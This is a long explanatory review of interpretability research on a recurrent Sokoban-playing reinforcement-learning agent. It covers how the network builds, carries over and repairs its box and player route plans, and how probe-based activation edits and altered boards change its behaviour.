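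This bears on the earlier question of whether two histories that end on the same board leave the same plan. In one history the agent made $N$ moves of its own, most of which changed the board, and in the other it made none and saw the same board throughout. In most levels the agent then took the same path for the next 30 steps, but in up to 40% the paths separated sooner. The test compares only behaviour, so the hidden states may have differed even where the paths matched. Some levels have only one sensible solution, and there the agent might take the same path from two rather different plans.

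Even this does not establish that the agent paces *in order to* think. It might walk back and forth because it is wavering between two half-formed plans. Waiting would remove such cycles too, because the plan would settle before the agent moved. Taufeeque and colleagues found a clear case of wavering in a level they designed with two equally good routes. The agent takes three steps to the right, comes back, and then goes left. They also used a probe to try to detect from the activations whether the agent is currently in a cycle. Its F1 score was only 31.0%, against 12.8% for a classifier that always predicts a cycle, so the network probably does not represent pacing as a separate activity.

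A retraining experiment gives some support to the idea that the agent has learned to move in cycles to gain time to think. The researchers added a "do nothing" move to the game, with a smaller penalty than the other moves, and trained new networks. These networks used idle moves for a larger share of their cycle steps, while the total number of cycle steps stayed about the same. We would expect this if the agent needs the time but not the movement. If cycles came only from wavering between routes, it is hard to see why idle moves would replace them. However, the new networks also differed in how well they played, with solve rates ranging from 70% down to 60%.

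The rewards explain why an agent would learn to pace on some levels and not on others. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and gains 10 for finishing a level. A six-step delay loses 0.6 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by a few percentage points. On an easy level that the agent solves 99% of the time, waiting can gain almost nothing, so the agent should start pushing at once.

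### When the benefit appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked how the benefit of waiting changed during training by comparing success with eight thinking steps and with none. A difference appeared within the first 70 million of the 2 billion training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium levels.

They suggest two reasons for the decline on medium levels: a better network needs less time for an easy problem, and it learns to pace where it does need time, so forced waiting adds less. If they are right, a network may gain little from thinking steps because it already takes the extra ticks it needs by walking in circles.

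Bush and colleagues looked more closely at the first 50 million steps of training, using saved copies of the network. For each copy, they counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps but failed without them. When the probes could read the walking and push labels well from a copy, that copy tended to gain more levels. Its decoded plans also improved more between the first and fifteenth ticks of waiting.

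The correlation fits the idea that the agent uses its plan to benefit from waiting, but it is not strong evidence. Nearly everything about a network improves in early training, so two unrelated abilities would also improve together. The count also leaves out levels that the agent loses by waiting, and the other network lost about one level this way for every three it gained.

### Why a missing move does so little harm

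The strong claim that plans form only over the agent's own steps is false for these agents. The network extends and revises its plan while the game executes none of its moves, and the agent needs this revision to win the corridor levels. To plan this way, the network needs more ticks on a board that is consistent with the plan so far.

Holding the board still during a thinking step creates a mismatch, because the agent has usually chosen a move that would have changed the board. For the network, the step is equivalent to a divergent replay in which the recorded player always does nothing. The mismatch is probably harmless because the decoded plan shows where and in which direction to move, but not when. Every direction in the plan still applies as long as the player and the boxes haven't moved.

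The held boards were all positions that the agent could have reached itself, and most were ordinary starting positions. The experimenters then returned control to the agent and scored the plan against its own later moves. The agent never had to repair a plan that someone else's moves had spoiled. Such moves would be a harder test, because they could take the agent off its planned route or push a box toward a different target from the one in the plan.

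The corridor levels give a rough idea of how long such a repair might take. If a route grows by about four squares per step, a new route of eight squares would need about two steps, plus the time the network takes to clear the old arrows. The network would have that time on a held board, but in a replay the recorded player would have made two more moves by then, and the new route might already be out of date.

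## How the weights carry a plan from one move to the next

How fast the network clears old arrows, and what makes it clear them, depends on its weights. Taufeeque and colleagues (ICLR 2026) traced much of this mechanism in their own agent. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), made bolder claims, including that the network has something like a value function, an internal estimate of how good each plan is.

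At every tick, the network recalculates each arrow in the plan from the arrows around it and the current board. It therefore keeps no fixed copy of a finished plan, and a new board can change the plan within a single step.

### A channel for each direction

The three layers have 96 output channels between them, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and sorted them into groups:

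| Group | Channels | What an active square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A box or the player will move here, with several directions mixed |
| Next action | 8 | The move to make now |
| Entity | 8 | A target is here, or in some channels a box or the player |
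| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The researchers call the 59 channels in the top three rows *path channels*. These hold the arrows that the probes decode. Some channels mark their direction with a large negative number instead of a positive one, so "active" here means a large value with the sign the channel uses, and "negative" means a value with the opposite sign.

To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations with a linear model. For the box channels, predictions based on both the current board and the agent's future moves had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% for predictions based on the board alone. For the agent-movement channels, the figures were 51% and 13%. The box and agent channels clearly contain information about the future, although the labels do not account for everything in them.

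### Two ways to carry a plan forward

In the formulas for the whole network, $h$ stood for everything the network carries over. Within a layer, the output $u$ and the cell state $c$ play different parts, so they need separate symbols. At tick $n$, layer $d$ computes four gates. Each gate $k$ starts from a weighted sum,

$$z_k = A_k * e(x_t) + B_k * u_{d-1}^{n} + C_k * u_d^{n-1} + b_k,$$

where $*$ applies a small grid of weights, called a kernel, around every square. The sum combines the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and the layer's own output from the previous tick. (The bottom layer uses the top layer's previous output instead. The formula leaves out the pooled summary and the edge marker.) The layer then computes

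$$i = \tanh z_i, \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad \phi = \sigma(z_\phi), \quad o = \tanh z_o,$$

$$c_d^n = \phi \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot j, \qquad u_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gate $i$ supplies new content, and $j$ sets how much of it enters the cell state. The forget gate $\phi$ sets how much of the old cell state stays. The output gate $o$ scales the result and can flip its sign, because this network uses $\tanh$ there instead of the usual $\sigma$.

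A plan can therefore reach the next tick in two ways. It can stay in the cell state, through the term $\phi \odot c_d^{n-1}$, which is what LSTM designers intended the cell state for. Or it can pass through the kernels, as the old output $u$ feeds into the new gates. To find out which matters, the researchers replaced one component at a time with its average value at the first tick of every step:

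| Component replaced by its average | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| Forget gate $\phi$ | 2.66% |
| Cell state $c$ | 21.28% |
| Output $u$ | 100% |
| Gate $i$, $j$ or $o$ | 100% |

These must be falls relative to the original solve rate, since the network solves only about 77% of medium levels to begin with.

The plan evidently passes from one move to the next mostly through the kernels. The researchers found the forget gate important only in channels that build up the next action, and they largely ignore the cell state in the rest of their analysis. This simplifies the analysis considerably, but a loss of about a fifth of the solved levels is not negligible. The total failures are also hard to interpret. Replacing $u$ with an average value removes the network's memory, but it also leaves the network working from values that match no real board, and either could explain why it solved nothing.

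This does not conflict with the high scores Bush and colleagues got from probes on the cell state. The networks differ, and Taufeeque and colleagues also report that the cell state looks very similar to the output, so a probe could read the plan from either.

### How a route grows

The kernels between path channels carry out most of the planning. Let $a_k(s)$ be the activation for direction $k$ at square $s$, with $s-k$ the square behind and $s+k$ the square ahead. Leaving out the gates and merging the channels for each direction, the published description comes to roughly this:

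$$a_k^{\text{new}}(s) = g\Big(\alpha\, a_k(s) + \beta\, a_k(s-k) + \gamma\, a_k(s+k) + \text{turns} - \delta \sum_{m \neq k} a_m(s) + E_k(s)\Big).$$

Here $g$ keeps the activations within bounds, and $E_k(s)$ is the contribution of fixed features such as walls, boxes and targets. This contribution comes from the encoder and the entity channels. The formula is simplified, since the real network spreads each term over several channels and layers.

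Routes begin with $E_k$. The encoder's kernels respond to a box or the player a few squares behind, or to a target a few squares ahead. In the box-right channel, for example, a box activates squares to its right and a target activates squares to its left. The first tick therefore produces a short piece at each end of the route. The network receives the board again at every tick, so it keeps creating these pieces as long as the boxes and targets are there.

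The terms with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lengthen the pieces. If the square behind already has an arrow pointing right, the $\beta$ term adds one to the current square, which extends a route forwards from a box. If the square ahead has one, the $\gamma$ term adds one to the current square, which extends a route backwards from a target. Other kernels handle turns by letting an arrow in one direction start an arrow in another on a neighbouring square. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route normally continues straight and turns when it can't go on.

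On a 20 by 20 level, arrows reached 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target within four steps, or about two squares per step from each end. These kernels also support the claim that plans grow from both ends, for which the earlier evidence was mainly selected pictures.

The clean patterns are averages over several channels. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels linking one box-down channel to another, many had the expected shape, but most did not. These kernels also don't explain why extension tends to head towards boxes and targets when they are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart.

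### Stopping, pruning and choosing

On their own, the extension terms would push a route past its target and through walls. The board prevents this by making $E_k$ negative on those squares. The researchers show this in a box-right channel, where the extension kernels spread activation onto the squares of the box and the target, and the stopping signals cancel it.

A clearly negative value at an obstacle can also remove a route that has already formed, because the terms with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ spread negative numbers in the same way as positive ones. If a route turns right and runs into a wall, the negative value at the wall lowers the value of the arrow just before it, which lowers the one before that, until the route has shrunk back to a square where another direction can take over. The conference paper calls this a form of backtracking.

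The researchers tested this by turning the negative value on a square into a positive one of the same size and checking whether the neighbouring arrow remained. It did in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, which hold moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% of cases in short-term channels. The researchers suggest that the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, including choosing between directions.

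The term with $\delta$ makes that choice. Arrows in different directions on the same square suppress one another, while $\alpha$ lets each reinforce itself. In a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down, both routes are visible after the first tick. The connections slightly favour "down", and within a couple of steps that route has suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This competition developed early in training, and by 19 million steps the average weights had become positive within a direction and negative between directions.

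The network then converts the box plan into a move. A second set of kernels copies each push arrow to the square behind it, where the player must stand to make the push. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which connect these pushing positions to the player. The next-action channels pick out the arrow at the player's current square and spread it over the whole board, where the output network reads it. An arrow elsewhere on the board doesn't directly affect the output in this way until the player or a box reaches its square.

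### Whether the activations are values

The earlier version of the paper calls the path-channel activations analogous to a value function, because strong activations win and negative ones eliminate a route. It also calls the network a mesa-optimizer, an AI that has learned in training to pursue a goal through its own reasoning. The conference abstract mentions neither idea and describes the kernels as representing "part of a learned transition model", meaning that they encode how a position changes when something moves. In the conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still describe the network as a mesa-optimizer with "sort of a value function".

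One of their own experiments shows why the softer wording is better. In a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7, they wrote both routes into the starting hidden state, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both routes and then kept the longer one, which had arrived with a stronger activation. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network kept the short one.

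The activations favour whichever route connects first or most strongly. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter route, because it takes less time to grow, but the activations do not measure length. A value function in the usual sense predicts reward, so it should rank a route of 7 squares above one of 13, because each step slightly reduces the reward. The network compares routes only through competition between activations at the squares where the routes conflict. This result is also consistent with the 2024 probing work of Taufeeque and colleagues, who did not find a separate value for each plan.

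### After a move

After a planned move, the network has to remove the used arrow from its stored plan and keep the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the encoder's contribution cancels that arrow when the board shows the player one square further on.

The player's position is also a useful cue for pushes, because after a push the player stands on the square with the used push arrow. But the player also walks over squares that a box will cross later, and the arrows on those squares have to remain or reappear. Just after a push, a box is directly in front of the player, which may help the network tell the two cases apart.

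A plan can use the same square twice. Suppose box A will go right from a square, and box B will later come to that square and go down. The two arrows would suppress each other if both were in competing channels, so the network keeps them in different ones. Short-term channels cover about the next 10 steps and compete with each other. Long-term channels cover roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead and do not compete, so "right" can be active in a short-term channel while "down" is held in a long-term one.

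Once box A has left, the "down" arrow moves from the long-term channels into the short-term ones. This shows up in activations averaged over many squares where one box left in some other direction and a later one went down. The long-term "down" channels were active well before the first box left, and the short-term ones became active only afterwards. The transfer happens mainly through the gate $j$. Most likely, the cancelled arrow had been suppressing "down" in the short-term channels at that square, and its removal allows the transfer.

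Short-term and long-term channels predict moves over different ranges. The researchers measured how well they do this with AUC, the probability that a square where the move will happen has a higher activation than one where it won't. The short-term box channels have an AUC above 95% for the next 10 steps, and the long-term ones approach this level for later moves. The map of arrows therefore contains a rough timetable, with earlier and later moves in separate channels. The published analysis shows no finer order among the later moves.

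### Removing the history

If the plan is stored in the path channels, removing their history should do more damage than removing the history of other channels. To test this, the researchers ran the network at each step on the previous board alone, starting from an empty hidden state. They then used the resulting activations to replace those in a chosen group of channels in the original run, while the other channels kept their full history, and let the network continue with the current board.

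| Channels without history | Number | Fall in solve rate | Approximate solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 77% |
| All other than path channels | 37 | 10.5% | 69% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 45% |
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 32% |

The tests used medium levels. The last column applies the drops to the network's normal solve rate of 76.6%. The random selection controls for group size, since 59 channels might matter more than 37 simply because there are more of them. With equal numbers, removing history from path channels still did about four times as much damage.

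This is a fairer test than filling the channels with averages, because the replacement values are ones the network would produce for a real board. However, some channels had a long history and others a short one, and this mismatch may have caused part of the loss.

The altered network also kept part of its plan. Its path channels had three ticks on the previous board and three on the current one, enough for a short route. In an ordinary game, the network would have had dozens of ticks by the tenth move, and it keeps the results of the earlier ones, so it does not have to recompute the same routes.

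Carrying a plan from one move to the next may also keep the agent committed to one choice. When two routes are about equally good, a network that starts afresh on every move could switch between them. A carried plan biases the network toward its first choice. The experiment can't separate this benefit from that of the extra computing time.

### Predictions for unexpected boards

The mechanism also implies what should happen when the next board is not the one the agent's move would have produced, though these implications are inferences, not findings from the paper. A plan could go wrong in three ways: it could be *weakened*, with arrows on too few squares; *stale*, fitting an earlier board; or *scrambled*, with arrows that don't join into a route.

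Much depends on how long an arrow lasts after the board stops supporting it. With no support from its neighbours or the board, an arrow in the sketch formula follows

$$a^{\text{new}} = \tanh(\alpha\, a).$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the arrow fades, so a stale plan would clear quickly. At $\alpha = 0.8$, at most about half of the arrow remains after one step of three ticks, and about 13% after three steps. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the arrow settles at a constant level and stays until something cancels it, so a stale plan could last for the rest of the game.

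The published weights don't give a single value of $\alpha$, because several channels in three layers support each arrow. Indirect evidence comes from boards far larger than those in training, where arrows fade as a route gets longer. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.4, the plan on one such board got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer prune it. The trained network therefore seems to be on the fading side, but perhaps not by much. Ordinary play doesn't help settle this, because the boxes and targets keep supporting most arrows while the agent follows its plan.

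If the recorded player makes the move that the agent would have made, the new board cancels the used arrow as usual and nothing else changes. The plan should also survive many changes in the order of moves. If the agent was going to push box A first but the recorded player pushes box B along the route the agent had planned for it, each push still uses up a correct arrow and leaves A's route in place. Problems should arise mainly where the two routes share a square, because the network would have B's arrow there in a long-term channel and A's in a short-term one.

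If the player does not move, there is no used step to cancel. The arrow under the player should stay and the agent should choose the same move again, unless the extra ticks change its plan, as they did in the thinking-step experiments.

When the player steps off the planned route without touching a box, the boxes, walls and targets stay where they were, so the push arrows keep their support and should mostly survive. The walking arrows need a repair, but the player has moved only one square, so a short extension from the new position should be enough to rejoin the old route. This could go wrong in two ways. If the new square already has an arrow for a later visit, the next-action channels could pick it up too early. If the player has walked along a later part of the route, the network would cancel a step that is still needed and have to fill the gap again.

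The researchers also mention that moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, in ways unrelated to the best solution. This makes even this prediction uncertain, because an unplanned step could disrupt the box routes in some levels even though no box has moved.

An unplanned push should do more damage, because the old route no longer starts at a box. The encoder immediately begins a new piece of route at the box's new position, and the piece at the target is still there. If the box has moved one square to the side of its old route, a turn may be enough to join the two pieces. If the box can now reach the target only from another side, the network must remove most of the old route and build a new one, which would take several steps. If the push has made the level unsolvable, the plan cannot be repaired, and arrows around the target may remain with no box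 to follow them.

The planned arrow on the box's old square is a particular problem because the player now stands there but arrived in a different direction from the planned push. The published account describes how the network cancels a step the agent had planned, and it is not clear that the same signal would remove an arrow in another direction. The routes of the other boxes should be less affected, since the network plans for each box separately, unless the pushed box now blocks another box's route or has become a better match for that box's target.

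Leftover arrows don't necessarily harm the agent's play. A push arrow on an empty square has no effect until a box arrives there, so a decoded plan could contain many wrong arrows while the agent still chose sensible moves. A probe's score may therefore fall further than the solve rate after control returns to the agent.

If only the player jumps to a distant square, the push arrows should survive, but the walking arrows will start from the wrong place. The player may land on a square with no arrow, and the agent would then have to choose a move before a new walking route had reached that square. If the boxes jump too, as they would if an experimenter skipped twenty moves of a recording, old and new routes would exist together and compete, and the old arrows would have an initial advantage because they are already strong. The plan would probably be scrambled for a few steps, which could be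 worse than starting with no plan. In training, an entirely different position always came with an empty hidden state, so the network had no occasion to learn to discard a complete plan at once.

The history-removal test gives a rough idea of how much the agent loses by starting its plan again. The agent still solved about 32% of medium levels when its path channels lost their older history on every move, and a single jump would force only one restart. If the new position is solvable and the old arrows fade, a few thinking steps should restore most of the plan. If the arrows do not fade, the agent should keep following parts of the old plan even after a long wait on the new board.

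## Boards and plans altered from outside

Researchers have come closest to testing these predictions by interfering with games in progress. In some experiments they changed the board in ways no legal move could, for instance by adding a wall. In others they edited the network's activations so the agent left its preferred route. The plan usually recovered from a single change of either kind, but in some games the network kept an old route after a better one opened up.

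### Twenty altered boards

Bush and colleagues altered Sokoban levels in four ways and published five examples of each. They designed the levels by hand so that the plans would be easy to see, and they give no success rates. For each example, they show the push arrows that a 1x1 probe decoded from one layer at the end of each of the first six steps.

| Change to the board | What happened to the plan | Outcome |
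|---|---|---|
| No player | Routes formed in all five examples, but in some levels of this kind they later disappeared | Formed as usual, sometimes weakened later |
| One or two extra boxes and targets | Routes formed in all five | Formed as usual |
| New wall across a planned route | The route changed in all five | Repaired |
| Wall removed, opening a shorter route | The route changed in three and stayed the same in two | Three repaired, two stale |

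A plan is "repaired" here when its arrows again form a good route for the current board. Bush and colleagues describe no example that ended with a scrambled plan.

Five examples can show that a network repairs its plan, but not how often. A network that repairs its plan only 55% of the time would still succeed on all five levels of a random sample about once in 20 attempts. These five levels were illustrations rather than a random sample, so they are even weaker evidence of the true rate.

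### No player, or too many boxes

The levels without a player had the usual walls, boxes and targets. The agent's moves had no effect, so the network received the same board at every step. These levels also differed from those in training, which all had a player. The network still built routes from boxes to targets in all five examples.

This fits what Taufeeque and colleagues found in the weights of their network, where boxes and targets are enough to start a route. Like the thinking-step experiments, it shows that a plan can form without the agent moving. The quality of the plans is less clear, because no box ever moved and so there were no correct labels to compare the arrows with. The pictures show only whether the arrows joined boxes to targets.

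In some levels, the network formed one of these plans, but many steps later the probe found no plan at all. The board never changed, so the plan could not have become stale. Bush and colleagues call this an unexplained curiosity and do not report how often it happened.

There are at least three possible reasons. Holding any board fixed for a long time may push the activations outside their usual range, as very long waits may have done in the other network. The player's absence could itself be the cause. Or the probe may have missed a plan that was still there, since Bush and colleagues had fitted it only to games with a player. Holding an ordinary board, with a player, for equally long could separate the first two explanations. Putting the player back would help test the third, because the agent might then act on a plan that the probe no longer detected.

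The levels with extra boxes are a milder test because the boxes were there from the start, so the network had no old plan to repair, and the agent played its own moves. Three levels had five boxes and five targets, and two had six of each. The result agrees with Guez and colleagues' earlier finding that a DRC trained on four boxes still plays well with seven. It matters here mainly because the probe could still read connected routes on boards unlike those it was fitted on.

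### A wall across the route

In another set of levels, Bush and colleagues let the game run for one step and then put a wall on a square that a planned push route crossed. If $T$ stands for the rules of the game and $W$ for the added wall, the next board was

$$x_1 = W\big(T(x_0, a_0)\big).$$

Apart from this one change, the agent was on its own path.

The arrows moved to a route around the new wall in all five examples, and some of the detours were long. In one level, the network had planned to push a box straight down to its target, but its new plan took the box right, down, left and then up. Since the pictures cover only six steps, each repair took at most five steps, or 15 ticks. This is consistent with the corridor levels, where routes grew by about four squares per step.

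The network coped well with walls that appeared in the middle of a game, although this never happened during training. Its routes often run into walls while they are growing, and the network has to prune those routes. A wall that appears later can set off the same process.

In the other network, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the pruning at a wall in one 20 by 20 level by making the negative activations there positive. The arrows then continued straight through the wall, and the plan was wrong.

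A recorded player can't build a wall, but can push a box into a corridor that another box was going to use. At first, this should affect the second box's route much as an added wall would. Unlike a wall, the blocking box can be pushed away again, so the best repair may be to clear the corridor and keep the old route. None of the added-wall examples tests this.

### A wall taken away

Removing a wall is a different kind of change, because the old plan still works. In these levels, Bush and colleagues took away a wall so that a box could reach its target by a shorter route. The network switched to the shorter route in only three of the five examples:

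| Wall removed after | Planned route before | Shorter route | Did the plan change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Up, right, down | Straight right | Yes |
| Step 1 | Around the wall | Straight down | Yes |
| Step 2 | Left, up, right | Right, up | Yes |
| Step 2 | Up and around the wall | Through the gap | No |
| Step 3 | Right, up, left, down | Left, up | No |

Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for other routes for those boxes. The timing fits this idea loosely. Both changes after step 1 led to a new plan, while the one after step 3 did not, and a route is more likely to be complete by step 3. According to the description of the first example, the network had also only begun to plan the long way round. But with only five cases, the pattern could easily be chance, and the two removals after step 2 had opposite results.

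The competition between routes that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the other network could have the same effect as a special marker for completed routes, so this network may not need one. After the wall disappears, a new route would have to grow from almost nothing while the old one is already at full strength. The old route is still unblocked, so nothing would trigger pruning. This would explain why the network responded to every added wall but not to every removed one.

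Training probably gave the network little reason to drop a working route and look for a shorter one. Walls never disappeared, and a slightly longer route lowers the reward very little. Dropping the working route could even be risky if the agent had to move before the new route was ready.

The three changes may also have had less to do with the shortcut than they appear to. Taufeeque and colleagues report that a slight change to an obstacle's shape sometimes switches their network to another plan for no apparent reason. An experimenter could check for this by removing walls without opening a useful route. If the plan often changed in those levels too, the three successes would be less impressive.

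These two stale plans are harmless in the sense that the agent could still solve the level by following them. A plan could become stale in the same way during a replay if the recorded player pushes a box out of the way and opens a shortcut for another box. If the player then used the shortcut, the decoded plan would score badly against the recording, even though it would still be a valid solution.

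### Sending the agent the long way round

Researchers can also alter the plan directly, without changing the board. Bush and colleagues did this on two sets of 200 levels, each set made up of 25 designs in eight orientations. In one set, the player can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the other, three boxes are already next to targets, and the fourth can be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. When the plan is not altered, the agent chooses the short route in both sets.

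The edit uses the probe's own weights. To strengthen class $k$ at a square, the researchers add the weight vector $w_k$ to the cell state $g$ there:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

At every step, they added the vector for "never" along the short route. They also added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route until the agent had made that move. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of about the same length.

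| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did much better than random ones in every layer, so the agent uses the information that the probes read, at least in these levels. The decoded plans changed too. In the published examples, the arrows followed the long way after four steps, including on squares where the researchers had added no direction, so the network had filled in the rest of the route itself.

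The random vectors worked surprisingly often on the player's route. Their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors. In layer 3, the spread was so wide that at least one set must have worked on most levels. Almost any strong disturbance to the short path may sometimes be enough to send the player along the other one. The box routes in layer 3 provide the cleanest evidence, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

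When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and edited only the direction, success fell much more for the player's route than for the box's. They suggest that the network plans walks mainly by avoiding certain squares and relies less on this for box routes. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones made the result worse, presumably by pushing the activations outside their normal range. Adding directions on more squares of the long way helped when the edits were weak but did harm when they were strong.

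These experiments do not show whether the imposed plan would last, because the "never" edits continued until the end of the level. Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which Bush and colleagues returned to the 200 corridor levels that the agent can't solve without thinking steps and tried to supply the missing part of the plan. They added an arrow for the player to enter the corridor, an arrow for the near box to move aside, or both.

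With a suitable layer and strength, the agent then solved levels that it would otherwise have failed. The arrow into the corridor worked well in layer 2, where the box arrow did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the corridor arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its routes in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

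The edits in the corridor levels stopped as soon as the near box had moved, and the agent had to finish the level without help. An imposed arrow can therefore have a lasting benefit when it leads towards a solution, because the board supports the rest of the plan once the near box is out of the way.

### Edits on hard levels

Those levels offer few choices, and the researchers knew in advance which route they wanted. Taufeeque and colleagues made a harder test in 2024 by editing plans at ordinary moments on hard Boxoban levels. They report that they needed a more precise edit to see an effect there. If $h$ holds the activations that the probe reads and $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction, the edited activations are

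$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h).$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that direction to $\alpha$. If the score is already at least $\alpha$, the formula changes nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other classes to zero, and they searched for the $\alpha$ that worked best.

The edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases for box directions, but in only 7.1% for the player's directions. Box edits tended to fail when they would have sent a box into an obvious trap, so the researchers also calculated a best-case score, which counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without creating such a trap. This score was 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player.

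The best-case score is weak evidence that traps explain the failures, because three attempts give more chances to succeed than one. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed 87% of the time ($1 - 0.507^3 \approx 0.87$). The same calculation for the player's directions gives 20%, almost exactly the reported score. The network may well resist pushes into traps, but showing this would require comparing edits that lead into traps with edits that don't.

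In their later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels directly, on 10,000 moves from Boxoban levels. They again counted a success if the agent took any of the alternative moves:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Probe directions for boxes | 82.5% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe directions for the player | 20.7% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
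| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Next-action channels | About 99% |

The next-action channels are so close to the output that changing them provides little evidence about long-term plans. For the player's directions, the probes gave weaker results than the channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the weight that the probes place on channels that merely correlate with the plan. They also note that the agent-movement channels affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and they had not limited the test to such moments.

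The correlations that the probes rely on may not hold on foreign boards, which is another reason a probe could decode the wrong arrows while the plan is intact. Reading the path channels directly should reduce this problem.

### After the editing stops

An edit also gives the agent a plan it did not produce itself, so stopping the edits tests whether the agent can recover. Taufeeque and colleagues report that when they stopped imposing a poor plan, the network in most cases formed a better one and followed it. They give no percentage but show two examples in simple levels.

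In an almost empty level, edits made with the box probe imposed a roundabout route for the first four steps. The agent followed it for those steps, but at the fifth, with no further editing, the network computed a simpler route and the agent left the imposed one. In the level with two equally good routes, where the agent had wavered, it followed the imposed route to the end after an edit on the first step only. A brief edit can evidently settle a choice between equally good routes, but it could not keep the agent on a worse one in the almost empty level.

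Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the recoveries and the failed pushes into traps may have the same cause. They had edited only the square where the box, target or player stood at that moment, and the activations for the other squares still held contradictory information from the network's own plan.

If that is right, the agent may have recovered because its old plan survived on the other squares and took effect again once the editing stopped. Or the network may have computed a new plan from the current board, as it does at every tick. In the almost empty level, the four imposed steps had presumably moved the box, so the network could not resume its old route from the beginning. It had to connect the box's new position to the target, although old arrows near the target may have helped.

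The cause of the recovery would matter a great deal in a replay, where the activations are unedited and the old plan is intact on every square but no longer matches the board. If the network recovered from the edit because old arrows persisted, that persistence would make it slow to adapt to another player's moves. If it recovered by recomputing the plan, it should adapt to those moves fairly well.

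The other experiments suggest that a network can both revise its plan when the board changes and keep an existing one. The network recomputed its routes when a new wall blocked them, but it sometimes kept a complete route when a better one opened. In the experiment with two partial routes in the starting hidden state, it completed and kept the longer one. That route had arrows on nearly every square, whereas the route imposed in the almost empty level had direct support only at the box's current position. A long connected route therefore seems to persist until the board blocks it, while a single imposed arrow needs support from the squares around it. This is an inference from a few examples in two different networks and has not been tested.

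On this reading, one unexpected move should often do little lasting harm. A push that blocks a planned route is a clear signal to change it, and the tests with added walls suggest that the network can do so within a few steps. The plan is more likely to become outdated when the move leaves the old route usable but no longer the best.

Moving a box by hand would be a closer test than moving a wall. One of the AI research agents in Du and Chung's study took a step toward this. It had developed a way to analyse how the Sokoban network updates its information about fixed walls and corridors. After a prompt to reassess its work, it applied the method to boxes and examined how changes in their positions affect planning. Du and Chung present this as an example of how the prompt improved the research, not as a finding about the network.

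A long run of moves the network did not choose would be harder still for it to handle. In the wall experiments, the network saw one change and then had several undisturbed steps to respond. The four imposed steps in the almost empty level came in a row, but each edit also changed the agent's own choice, so the next board matched the move it had just selected. In a replay, the network could choose one move and see the result of another dozens of times, with no chance to finish repairing its plan before it needed to repair it again.

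## Other networks and other puzzles

During a long run of another player's moves, a network would have to keep rebuilding its plan from new boards. How well it could do this depends on how much of the plan it can compute from the current board and how much it has to carry over from earlier ones. Some networks that play Sokoban have no memory, so comparing them with networks that do helps to separate these two factors.

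The DRC applies the same layers to a board several times before it moves, once per tick, and carries its activations over to the next board. Other networks do only one of these things or neither. An old plan can conflict with a new position only if activations carry over. The agent in *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) runs the same layers up to 16 times on one board and then starts afresh on the next. A ResNet (residual network), a feedforward network in which each block adds its result to its input, runs through its layers once and carries nothing over to the next board.

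| Network | Repeats its layers on one board | Carries activations to the next board |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), DRC(1,9) | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(9,1), DRC(1,1) | No | Yes |
| Looped Actor | Yes | No |
| ResNet | No | No |

### Plans from the current board alone

Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks for 250 million steps, as long as their main DRC. If $G$ stands for the whole network up to some block, the activations there are

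$$z_t = G(x_t).$$

In a ResNet, two games that reach the same board therefore produce exactly the same activations and decoded plan. The plan may be bad, but it can't be left over from an earlier board, so a ResNet would be a useful control in a replay experiment. The probe's labels are also simpler. If the agent always takes its most probable move, the current board and the weights determine the rest of the game, so the formal definition of a label doesn't need to include earlier boards.

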